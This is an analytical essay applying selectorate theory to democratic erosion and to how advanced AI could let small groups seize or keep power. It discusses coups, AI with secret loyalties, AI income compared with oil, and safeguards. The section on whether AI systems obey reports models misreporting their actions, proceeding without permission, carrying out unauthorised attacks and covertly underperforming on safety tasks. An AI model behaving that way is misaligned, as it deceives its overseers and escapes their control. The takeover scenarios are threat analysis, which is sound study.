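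In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale University press release, Svolik said the result makes it unsurprising that voters in Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela failed to stop their leaders. The explanation also fits the Social Democrats' choice in Germany and the loyalty of Yoon's party. But the experiment suggests that voters could have stopped some of these leaders. If 13 percent of Erdoğan's voters had switched sides in the 2023 run-off, he would have lost with about 45 percent. Perhaps the voters most troubled by his conduct had left him years earlier, in which case the run-off result reflects only those who remained.

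A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly repeated Graham and Svolik's experiment. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser reproduced the results of a related experiment in five countries, but they reanalysed the original data rather than questioning new voters.

### Do small steps prevent defection?

Another explanation is that no single change is serious enough to make supporters leave. Yeung tested this in January 2024 with 4,234 American adults. Each respondent read about a governor who shared their policy preferences and, unless they were independents, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove him. The undemocratic actions ranged from barring election officials from accepting private funds to abolishing the state's bipartisan election commission.

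| Order of the governor's actions | Voted to remove him after the first | Never voted to remove him |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 30% | 18–19% |
| Most severe first | 52% | 18–19% |
| Controversial but not undemocratic | not comparable | 40% |

Starting with mild actions delayed removal but did not prevent it. By the sixth action, the order made almost no difference. Mild actions therefore seem to give a leader time more than lasting loyalty. This fits events in Seoul, where Yoon began with the most severe step available and met resistance within hours.

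About four in five of Yeung's respondents eventually turned against a governor of their own party, which looks much more hopeful than Graham and Svolik's results. But 60 percent voted at least once to remove a governor who had merely vetoed a bill, delayed a budget or provided poor services, so the undemocratic actions added only about 21 percentage points. Respondents could also remove the governor without putting the other party in power, and reluctance to help that party win seems to keep voters loyal.

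Most importantly, the governor's early actions did not make him harder to remove, while Orbán's did. Hungarians who objected to Orbán's first changes could not vote him out until 2014, and by then he had rewritten the election law. In Venezuela, Chávez's supporters were on the Supreme Court more than a decade before Maduro needed them. If each step raises the number of defectors required to remove the leader, a delay of a few years in opposing him can matter more than the final level of opposition.

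### Were these coalitions ever large enough?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect mid-sized coalitions to be unstable, so selectorate theorists can say that all four countries had not yet reached the coalition size at which democracy becomes permanent, regardless of their constitutions.

This is convincing for Germany, where a chancellor could stay in office after losing a vote 512 to 42, and partly convincing for Turkey, where soldiers and judges could remove an elected government. It is less convincing for Venezuela and Hungary. The table shows how many people voted for the decisions that let leaders change the rules.

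| Decision | Share of votes cast | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela's new constitution, 1999 | 72% | about 30% |
| Hungary's election, 2010 | 53% | about 34% |
| Turkey's judicial reform, 2010 | 58% | about 42% |
| Turkey's presidential system, 2017 | 51% | about 43% |

All these figures are between a quarter and a half of the electorate, the range that counts as a large coalition in most democracies. They are also far above the turning point in the theorists' numerical example, which is less than 4 percent of the selectorate. A Hungarian prime minister could be below the turning point only if public goods were extremely expensive.

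The theorists' defence is informative only if a measure taken beforehand could have shown that the coalition was too small. Their older index of coalition size, W, can be roughly reconstructed from Polity scores. Hungary had Polity's maximum score of 10 throughout the 2000s, which requires full marks on every component, so its W was 1, the same as Britain's. Venezuela scored 8 when Chávez was elected, and its W was at least 0.75 because it had a civilian government and open, competitive presidential elections. Turkey's W was at most 0.75 in years when its score for political competition was 4. Weimar Germany's total score was only 6, but its W cannot be calculated from the total alone.

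South Korea's Polity score was 8 before martial law, and Hungary's was 10 before Orbán began to change the rules, so the scores gave no reason to expect South Korea's democracy to resist a takeover better than Hungary's. Hungary's score also stayed at 10 for years after the changes began.

The newer index that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built from V-Dem's ratings would probably record the decline better. But no score on it marks the point at which democracy becomes permanent, so even an exact figure for Hungary in 2009 would not show whether the country had passed that point. The theorists could estimate the point from democracies that broke down before 2000, then check whether Hungary, Venezuela and South Korea were above it before their leaders acted. If Hungary was above it, they would need another explanation for the 16 years under Orbán.

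The basic selectorate model uses one number, W, for both the supporters a leader needs to stay in office and the supporters needed to change the rules. In Hungary, the same voters were enough for both. In South Korea, Yoon had enough voters to become president, but without a majority in the Assembly he could not change the rules legally and had to rely on soldiers. To cover both cases, the model would need to separate the two numbers.

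## Could AI let a leader rule with fewer loyal people?

Leaders who tried to narrow their coalitions still needed people to carry out their orders. Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt in Seoul failed partly because many of his soldiers moved slowly. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work governments, armies and firms now rely on people for, could remove that need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that such AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

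They assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks, and could also control robots. In 2025, many researchers and company leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, though others disagreed.

### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

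Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. Forethought expects competition to push armies to replace many of these people with machines, and some political leaders to want machines because they are more obedient. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

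Automating only part of an army could let a leader rule with fewer loyal people. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Replacing loyal people with AI lowers W, the size of the winning coalition. A rival can offer a general money and a post to switch sides, but such offers don't work on a machine that takes orders only from the leader.

The table uses the worked example from the 2008 model, a coalition of 500, to show how much this could affect coup plotters. It extends the earlier calculation to smaller plots and gives the lowest chance of success at which a member gains by joining.

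| Supporters the new leader needs | Impatient members (δ = 0.5) | Patient members (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | never |
| 5 | 43% | never |
| 2 | 28% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 62% |

Patient members would turn down a plot that needed ten people even if it were certain to succeed, but they would join one that needed two if its chances were good enough. A smaller plot can be worth joining at lower odds because fewer people share the spoils. This calculation leaves out conscience and the fear of prison, which presumably stop most officers from plotting, however large the reward.

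Needing one supporter is also very different from needing none. An impatient leader who needs one supporter spends about 25 percent of revenue to keep that person, because a rival can still bid for them. Ten supporters would cost her only slightly more, at 28 percent. If she needs no supporters, she can keep all the revenue and has no reason to provide public goods. Forethought warns that a new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup.

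Those allies may not help if they expect machines to replace them soon. Like a dying leader, the ruler could not promise them future rewards. In the model, she would then have to spend all the revenue to match a rival's full bid. A ruler who openly planned to automate her supporters' jobs would therefore risk losing power until she had finished, so she has good reason to hide the plan.

### Machines that secretly answer to someone else

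An AI company could also build systems that appear to serve an army or a government but secretly serve someone else. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to do this, because obedient AI systems inside the company could do the work without any employee knowing.

The selectorate model does not allow for a challenger who already controls the army's machines. Such a challenger does not have to win over any of the leader's supporters, so the leader cannot protect herself by paying them more.

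It is uncertain whether anyone could keep such a loyalty secret. In 2025 developers could train AI systems to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and detection methods should improve too. Forethought worries that a company far ahead of its competitors would also be far ahead of its auditors.

The same lead could give a few executives or officials exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons research and political strategy. They could then attempt a coup even if the army had automated nothing. The selectorate model assumes that both sides need equally large coalitions, but a group with a large enough technical lead could need far fewer supporters than its opponents.

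### The law still counts votes

Automation mainly reduces how many people a leader needs to help break the rules. A prime minister who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need someone to silence the election commission and disperse the crowds, and obedient machines could do both. Replacing soldiers with machines does not change how many votes she needs to stay in office lawfully.

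The danger depends on whose orders the machines are built to obey first. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines built to obey the courts over the president would preserve this protection. They might be more dependable than soldiers, who have often followed illegal orders. Automation could make a coup harder if designers and legislators made the right choices in advance.

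Most takeovers by elected leaders in recent years needed few soldiers. AI could still help such leaders, because governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. Cheap AI labour would make it easier to watch opponents and enforce laws selectively against them. A president who replaced an election commission's staff with loyal AI systems would also remove people who might expose a false count. But Chávez, Erdoğan and Orbán weakened the checks on their power without AI, so AI would mainly speed up a process that already happens.

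### Could elections continue but stop mattering?

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that large projects currently need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such a project has to persuade its workers that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone, and most citizens would lose the power they get from being able to withhold their work.

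Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, objected that people would be outraged if anyone tried to take away voting rights that earlier generations had struggled to win. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she fears a future in which political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. In that future, nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best government handouts wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

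Selectorate theorists could classify this country in two ways. If the president is the leader, W is still large and democracy has lasted, as the theory predicts, although the president decides very little. If the oligarchs are the leaders because they make the important decisions, W is tiny. The theorists' indices measure elections and parties, so the first classification would fit them better. By the theory's measures, democracy could therefore be permanent even after voters had lost most of their influence.

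But voters who can still choose a government could elect one that breaks up the companies. Hadshar's case therefore rests on the claim that people would not notice what was happening or could not agree on a response. She argues that events may move so quickly that journalists and judges have to rely on AI systems to follow them, and that the owners of those systems could influence what they learn. The worry is reasonable, but she supports it with an imagined scenario rather than evidence that this has begun to happen.

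Hadshar also describes forces that work against concentration of power. Competition could give consumers access to increasingly capable systems, and AI could make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of millions of people. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if a handful of people made all the important decisions. She told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its current level.

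### Facial recognition and protest in China

Research on facial recognition in China provides some direct evidence that AI helps rulers control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest since the early 2010s with records of public security agencies' purchases. After unrest in an area, its agencies bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

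Police tend to buy facial-recognition technology where they expect trouble, which made it harder to find out whether the technology worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already acquired more of the technology. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect calmer conditions in places that buy a lot of technology.

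Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a modest example of machines replacing people a ruler relies on, although the ruler still needs staff to operate them. The purchases also strengthened the industry that makes the technology. Two years after winning its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, or 49 percent more, than it otherwise would have.

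In the selectorate model, technology such as automated policing lowers the chance that a revolt succeeds. Automated policing would protect a dying ruler as well as a healthy one, whereas human supporters might stand aside when their ruler is dying, as the Shah of Iran's did. Supporters would have less reason to doubt the leader's future, so a coup would also become less likely.

If AI removed leaders' fear of the public, institutions might still change little on average. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that this fear rarely leads leaders to enlarge the coalition much.

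Beraja and colleagues studied street protest under a government that was already authoritarian, so their results cannot show whether the same technology would help an elected leader become a dictator. They also do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, but it reveals little about a general's loyalty.

### Would surveillance show supporters who is safe?

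More advanced AI might be able to judge the loyalty of generals and ministers from their messages, contacts and movements. This could remove the uncertainty that makes members of a large coalition resist a purge.

Melnick and colleagues' model, in which a leader gradually learns which supporters she dislikes, shows how quickly that uncertainty could disappear. Suppose again that she likes half of the people around her, but surveillance raises her chance of recognising a disliked supporter in each period from 20 to 80 percent.

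| Periods since she took office | Risk of removal without surveillance | Risk of removal with surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.6% |

Supporters who are still in place after three periods of surveillance can be about 99 percent sure that the leader likes them, compared with about 66 percent without surveillance. But the 40 percent risk at the start gives supporters a strong reason to desert a new leader before she has learned much about them.

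Certainty about who would survive a purge also gives the leader opponents. If all 500 members of a coalition know which ten would be kept, those ten have a reason to help and the other 490 know they would lose. In the model, the leader falls if just one of the 490 defects in time. A purge this deep would work only if the ten favourites and their machines could carry it out against everyone else. Surveillance is therefore much more dangerous to a large coalition when the leader also has automated force.

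Supporters may not learn what the leader knows, because they cannot just take her word that the system has judged them loyal. Surviving earlier purges is better evidence, but it shows only that she likes them, not that she will keep them once a machine can do their work.

### AI companies as essential supporters

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends on the people who build and maintain the machines, and few organisations can do that work. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test for AI systems. Chip suppliers and data-centre operators could also become essential. Data centres are concentrated and vulnerable, so a ruler would need the loyalty of whoever guards them and keeps them running.

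How much these suppliers could demand depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. In the worked case with δ at 0.5, a leader who needs one supporter and can choose from 1,000 candidates keeps 75 percent of revenue. If only three companies can do the job, she keeps 64 percent. If only one can, she has to give up all of it, because any new ruler would need that company too, so it would lose nothing if she were replaced.

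Powerful suppliers would limit the ruler, but they would not be a good substitute for voters. A coalition of three company heads is still tiny, and its members could ask for contracts and legal exemptions instead of public goods. An alliance between a president and a few AI companies would resemble a junta, one of the arrangements coalition members like best.

Company employees are more numerous and might refuse to take part. Many researchers currently need access to the most powerful systems to do their jobs, so they could notice misuse. But Forethought expects AI to take over much of AI research, which could leave only senior executives with access. Employees may therefore lose their power once AI can do their work.

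### Would AI systems obey?

A ruler can replace people with AI only if it reliably follows orders, and AI companies cannot yet guarantee that. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had sometimes misreported its actions in tests and gone ahead with tasks without asking permission.

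OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, but without internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether it followed human intentions. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

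The evidence on whether AI systems are becoming more obedient is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29 percent of runs and the older model in 6 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and signs that the attacks were not real may have affected the model's behaviour.

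Some AI systems do poor work without openly refusing, much as Yoon's soldiers did. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a test in which OpenAI gave the model matching coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model met about 10 percent of the hidden requirements when the task was safety research and about 16 percent when the task was making AI more capable. OpenAI found no evidence that the difference was strategic.

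Failures like these might persuade a ruler to keep more human soldiers, but they protect democracy less well than soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, because a machine that exceeds its orders could just as easily start a coup as prevent one. Forethought adds that a group might seize power with machines that only appear loyal, and then lose it to them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems more obedient, so these failures may not hold rulers back for long.

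### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Forethought proposes rules, technical checks and ways of dividing control over AI. They would affect different parts of the selectorate model.

| Proposed safeguard | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Divide command of military machines among many officers | Raises the number of people whose refusal matters |
| Train AI systems to reject illegal orders | Stops a leader from avoiding refusal by replacing people |
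| Ban the use of autonomous weapons against citizens | Keeps human soldiers necessary for suppressing a revolt |
| Inspect AI systems for secret loyalties | Makes a challenger win over real supporters |
| Give legislators, auditors and other parties access to advanced AI | Reduces the advantage of a leader or challenger with private access |
| Disclose how powerful AI is used and protect whistleblowers | Helps coalition members learn of a purge in time to defect |

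Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several independent companies, so that no company with a secret plan controls enough machines for a coup. The selectorate model suggests that this would also restrain a ruler if each company controlled part of the army and she needed all of them, because W would rise. If any one company could supply the whole army, she would have more companies to choose from but still need only one. The selectorate would grow while the coalition stayed the same size, making each company easier to replace and more eager to please her.

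Training AI systems to follow the law is hard because a president and a supreme court may disagree about what the law requires. If the systems always deferred to a committee, its members could use them to take power. Forethought does not offer a complete solution, but recommends testing AI systems on a very wide range of difficult cases before anyone depends on them.

Some safeguards against one possible usurper help another. Hadshar told Qureshi that inspections for secret loyalties might stop a company from staging a coup, but could also stop a well-meaning company from disabling systems that a government was abusing. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by a company less likely, but could make it easier for officials to misuse their position.

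A leader who wants to seize power will also try to remove the safeguards. Forethought argues that they would still help, because some people will attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arises, and because a government cannot change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. Contracts would be weak protection against a leader like Orbán, whose party could change any law. Dividing command among officers looks stronger, since each would lose influence if the leader took back control. But like the members of a large coalition, the officers would have to discover her plan before she carried it out.

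## Would income from AI free governments from their citizens?

AI might make a president need her citizens less even if she never gave a robot an unlawful order. Most governments depend on taxes on what people earn and spend, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and free to do productive work. If machines did most of that work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose this reason to look after people. People would also lose the power they have because they can stop working.

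### Three versions of the argument

Garfinkel (2021) begins *Is democracy a fad?* by observing that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracies have been common for only about two hundred. Democracy flourished in ancient Greece for a similar length of time and then disappeared.

Garfinkel suspects that industrialization explains the modern rise of democracy, and draws on Acemoglu and Robinson for the reasons. Landowners feared that voters would take their land, which is easy to divide among the poor. Factory owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from schools that trained their workers, as Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* also argues about Britain and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Refusing to share power also became dangerous once the poor lived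 in cities and served in mass armies.

Full automation would reverse these changes. Strikes and refusals to serve would no longer threaten anyone, and the rich would gain nothing from educating the poor. Most people might live on welfare payments and demand more redistribution, so the rich would have more to fear from elections. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, Garfinkel thinks there is about a four-in-five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

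His explanation concerns why elites first accept democracy, but the conditions that create a democracy may differ from those that sustain it. Przeworski and Limongi found that wealth sustained democracies much more reliably than it created them. An elite that would never have agreed to elections may still find it hard to abolish them once parties, courts and voters have had a century to get used to them.

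Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. In their view, AI would remove the first reason. They compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

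Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that nobody has to plan or even want such a change. Economies and states serve people partly because they can't function without human workers, soldiers and officials. As organisations replace people with AI to save money or keep up with competitors, this reason to serve people weakens. People's loss of influence in one area then spreads to others. For example, a company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that relies on the company's taxes has good reason to listen.

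In Garfinkel's account, the danger comes from an elite that has more to fear from voters. In Drago and Laine's, it comes from governments that have less to gain from citizens, and in Kulveit and colleagues', it comes from many separate decisions that nobody coordinates. Selectorate theory is most relevant to Drago and Laine's account, because W, the size of the winning coalition, concerns the second reason they give for governments to look after people.

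They underrate that reason when they discuss schools. They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but expect governments to stop funding schools once education no longer raises revenue. A prime minister who needs the votes of a quarter of the electorate would still fund schools if parents voted on the issue, even if their children would never pay tax.

### Free resources in the selectorate model

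Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included income of this kind in their 2008 model. They call it free resources, meaning government income, such as oil rents or foreign aid, that does not depend on citizens' work. The government's revenue is

revenue = R + N × r × f(g)

Here R is free resources, N is the number of residents, r is the tax rate and f(g) is output per person. Output rises with g, the quantity of public goods, because healthy and well-informed people produce more. Each unit of public goods therefore earns back part of its price, p, and the leader's real cost for one more unit is

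net price = p − N × r × (extra output per person from that unit)

When revenue comes from oil or AI, the second term disappears and the leader pays the full price.

In the theorists' numerical example, 10,000 people pay half of their output in tax. A leader who needed no supporters would still supply 156 units of public goods, because up to that point each unit brings in more tax than it costs. The table applies the theorists' equations to a case in which an equal amount of AI income replaces all of the government's revenue and output no longer depends on citizens. The results are not published figures, and they leave out the threat of revolt.

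| Coalition size (W) | Public goods when citizens pay the taxes | Public goods when AI provides the income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 9 | −96% |
| 500 | 439 | 234 | −47% |
| 2,500 | 580 | 504 | −13% |
| 5,000 | 611 | 577 | −6% |

Once a leader with 20 supporters has income from AI, she nearly stops providing public goods, because she had provided them almost entirely to raise tax revenue. A president who needs 5,000 supporters hardly changes her policy, because public goods are still the cheapest way to satisfy so many people. The theory therefore predicts that a large-coalition state would spend AI income on its citizens. The danger depends on how large the coalition is when the income arrives.

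The model leaves out wages, so this prediction is less comforting than it looks. Citizens who lost their jobs to AI would need far more from the government than before to maintain their standard of living, and 577 units of public goods would not make up for a lost salary.

AI income also makes a small coalition more tempting. In the example, a president with 5,000 supporters keeps about 1,200 of the revenue for herself when citizens pay the taxes. If she could cut her coalition to 20, she would keep about 23,400. With AI income, the same cut would raise her share from about 4,700 to 90,300, so she would gain almost four times as much from it. The cut also reduces total tax revenue from about 125,000 to 74,000 because she neglects the citizens who pay it, while AI income would stay the same however badly she treated them.

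But her supporters would also have more reason to stop her. A voter she dropped would see public goods fall from 611 units to 210 if citizens paid the taxes, but from 577 to 16 if AI provided the income. Both sides would therefore have more at stake, and the outcome would depend even more on whether her supporters noticed the plan in time.

### What happened to countries with oil and aid?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on up to 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. They counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions, and separated cases where unrest had risen over the previous five years from those where it had fallen. They expected free resources to do the most harm when unrest was rising, because leaders with such income can better afford to suppress the public.

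In small-coalition regimes with rising unrest, oil exports worth 10 percent of the economy were associated with a fall of about 0.02 in W over the next five years. This study used the older index, which moves in steps of 0.25, so the average effect is equivalent to one country in twelve falling by a single step. Where unrest was declining, oil had no statistically significant effect on W.

The theory also predicts that the effect weakens as coalitions grow, but the results are mixed. When the theorists used W, the estimated effect of oil shrank only slightly in larger coalitions, and the difference was statistically insignificant. When they used Polity's democracy score instead, the effect weakened clearly, although about 40 percent of it remained at the top of the scale. With that score, however, oil was also associated with less democracy where unrest was declining, which the theory does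 not predict.

The results for policy fit the theory better. The theorists measured what they called core public goods, which help people to organise, in about 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index combined civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes and whether the government published its tax revenue. When unrest was rising, oil or aid worth 10 percent of the economy lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years in countries with the smallest coalitions, and had no effect in those with the largest. One flaw is that general strikes count both as unrest and as evidence of freedom.

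Where unrest was rising, foreign aid was associated with more democracy if W was already above about 0.3. In regimes with smaller coalitions, it tended to be associated with less democracy, though not significantly when the theorists used W to measure coalition size. As the theory implies, the same kind of income can therefore help or harm democracy, depending on which regime receives it.

In their companion study of leaders' survival, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked at changes over three years and found similar effects. Oil income worth 10 percent of the economy was associated with a fall of about 0.014 in W, and free resources had no measurable effect where the coalition was already large. Non-tax income of the same size roughly halved a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office but did not change the risk for large-coalition leaders. They cite Benin and Zambia, which became more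 democratic after international lenders withdrew support, while French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

Some researchers conclude that the source of a country's wealth matters more than the amount. If they are right, a country that grew rich through AI might not enjoy the protection that wealth has given other democracies. Przeworski and Limongi's evidence that rich democracies survive excludes the countries most dependent on oil, so it comes from places where most people's work still mattered.

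### Is there really a resource curse?

Many political scientists believe that oil helps dictators survive, an effect some call the political resource curse. The evidence used to come mainly from comparing oil-rich countries with others, which mixes the effect of oil with the effects of religion, region and colonial history. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past, going back to before many of them produced oil. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic.

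Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect of oil has changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data with this change in mind and found that oil became an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s.

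The reply is persuasive, because oil can't free a ruler from depending on taxpayers if somebody else collects the money. But it mainly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic. A rich democracy with a large AI industry is more like an established democracy that suddenly gains oil income, and the reply is weaker evidence that such a democracy would collapse.

Dictatorships also differ in how they use oil money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

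Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt, which can persuade a ruler to build a welfare state. This conflicts with selectorate theory's model, in which a ruler with few supporters and plenty of oil usually responds to unrest by cutting public goods. Oman's sultan instead expanded public services rapidly. Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that the risk of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect most threats early and use cheap drones against an uprising.

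### Norway and Venezuela

Norway is the best-known example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. When it discovered large oil fields in 1969, it already had competitive elections, honest officials and a critical press. Its government now gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. It invests this income in a fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person.

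Selectorate theorists can point out that Norwegian prime ministers needed many supporters when the oil money arrived, and so spent it on the public. The theory explains less easily why they saved so much, since a prime minister who needs votes at the next election would usually gain more by spending the money at once. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, attributes the country's success partly to its efficient civil service and legal system, and questions how far other countries could copy it.

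Venezuela's oil exports took off in the 1920s under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, so the income first arrived when the winning coalition was small. This contrast with Norway fits the theory, but a small coalition at the start did not rule out democracy later. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for about forty years while relying largely on oil income.

Venezuela's later collapse is harder to explain with the theory, because the country's score on the older index was fairly high when Hugo Chávez took office. Control of the state oil company gave him, and later his successor, money that hostile taxpayers could not withhold. A large coalition can therefore make a leader spend free resources on the public for years, yet fail to stop the government from narrowing the coalition later.

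Two countries are too few to show which history is more typical. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports the theory's emphasis on timing, but countries that were democratic when they found oil also tended to have better courts and officials, as Norway did.

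### How would AI differ from oil?

Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state, while income from AI goes first to private companies. Governments would have to tax that income, much as they had to bargain with foreign oil companies before the 1970s. If they taxed it lightly, the owners of AI companies, but not governments, would become more independent of citizens. Andersen and Ross's reply to Haber and Menaldo suggests that the political danger would then come from companies, rather than presidents, controlling the money.

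Most countries might never receive this income. If a country without large AI companies replaced its workers with foreign AI systems, it would lose taxes on wages and gain little in return. Its leader would have less money than before and no free resources to share, so selectorate theory gives no reason to expect an outcome like Norway's there, however large the coalition.

Competition between countries could limit how much income from AI reaches citizens. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that let the companies reinvest. This is a reasonable worry, but governments already tax companies that could move abroad, despite the same pressure, and data centres are hard to move once built. A leader who needs millions of votes also has a strong reason to accept slower growth if the alternative is mass poverty.

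The biggest difference between oil and AI is that oil produces income without replacing most workers. An oil state still needs doctors, drivers, soldiers and people to run the wells. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring him down a few months later. Even free resources such as oil required some work from citizens, which gave those workers power, and advanced AI could remove the need for that work.

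Hadshar told Qureshi that AI would also let the rich turn money into labour much faster. A billionaire who wants more workers today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, whereas an AI workforce can grow as fast as its owner can pay for computing power.

The selectorate model does not fully capture this loss. In the model, people outside the coalition can put pressure on a leader only by rebelling. A strike can also put pressure on a leader, without anyone trying to overthrow the government, and it works even for people whose votes the leader doesn't need. If AI made strikes harmless, the size of the winning coalition (W) would stay the same, but supporters of the losing party would have less protection between elections. Voters in the coalition would keep their main source of power, because workers replaced by machines can still vote.

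The argument from lost income is therefore more worrying for dictatorships than for democracies, and Drago and Laine partly accept this. They describe democracy as "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping the curse, but they also expect the incentives to pull democracies towards authoritarian rule. A democracy that relied on AI income would lose some defences against the kind of takeover that happened in Venezuela, because public servants and taxpayers who objected would have much less to withhold.

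Oil also runs out eventually, which encourages rulers to develop other industries and train workers for them. Saudi Arabia has begun doing this while also changing its treatment of women. A state that relied on income from AI would have less reason to prepare for losing it.

### Has the substitution begun?

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on corporations made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. That figure covers all companies, so AI companies account for only part of it. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75 percent from oil.

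If all other revenue stayed the same, income from AI would have to equal 43 percent of a government's current revenue to make up as large a share of the total as oil does in Norway, and 300 percent to match Saudi Arabia. The share would rise faster if unemployment reduced taxes on wages, but a high share could then also mean that the government was becoming poorer.

Investment in AI is a less reliable sign that governments are coming to depend less on their citizens. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that broadly accepts the argument about lost leverage, notes that AI-related investment has contributed to US economic growth, but warns that this does not measure what AI produces or show that workers have already become economically irrelevant. A data centre costs its owner money for years before it earns any, and building it employs people.

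Employment would probably change before tax revenue does. Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer junior staff first, then dismiss the junior staff they have, and then dismiss more senior staff. A fall in junior hiring would fit their forecast but would not show that the later stages must follow. Laws, unions and the need for personal trust could slow the process, and companies might earn more from AI that does particular tasks well than from AI that replaces whole jobs.

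Voters may see jobs disappear while governments still depend heavily on their taxes and leaders still need their votes. Norway's politicians decided how to share its oil wealth under similar conditions. Voters would be in a much weaker position to secure a share of AI income if they waited until it was paying for the government.
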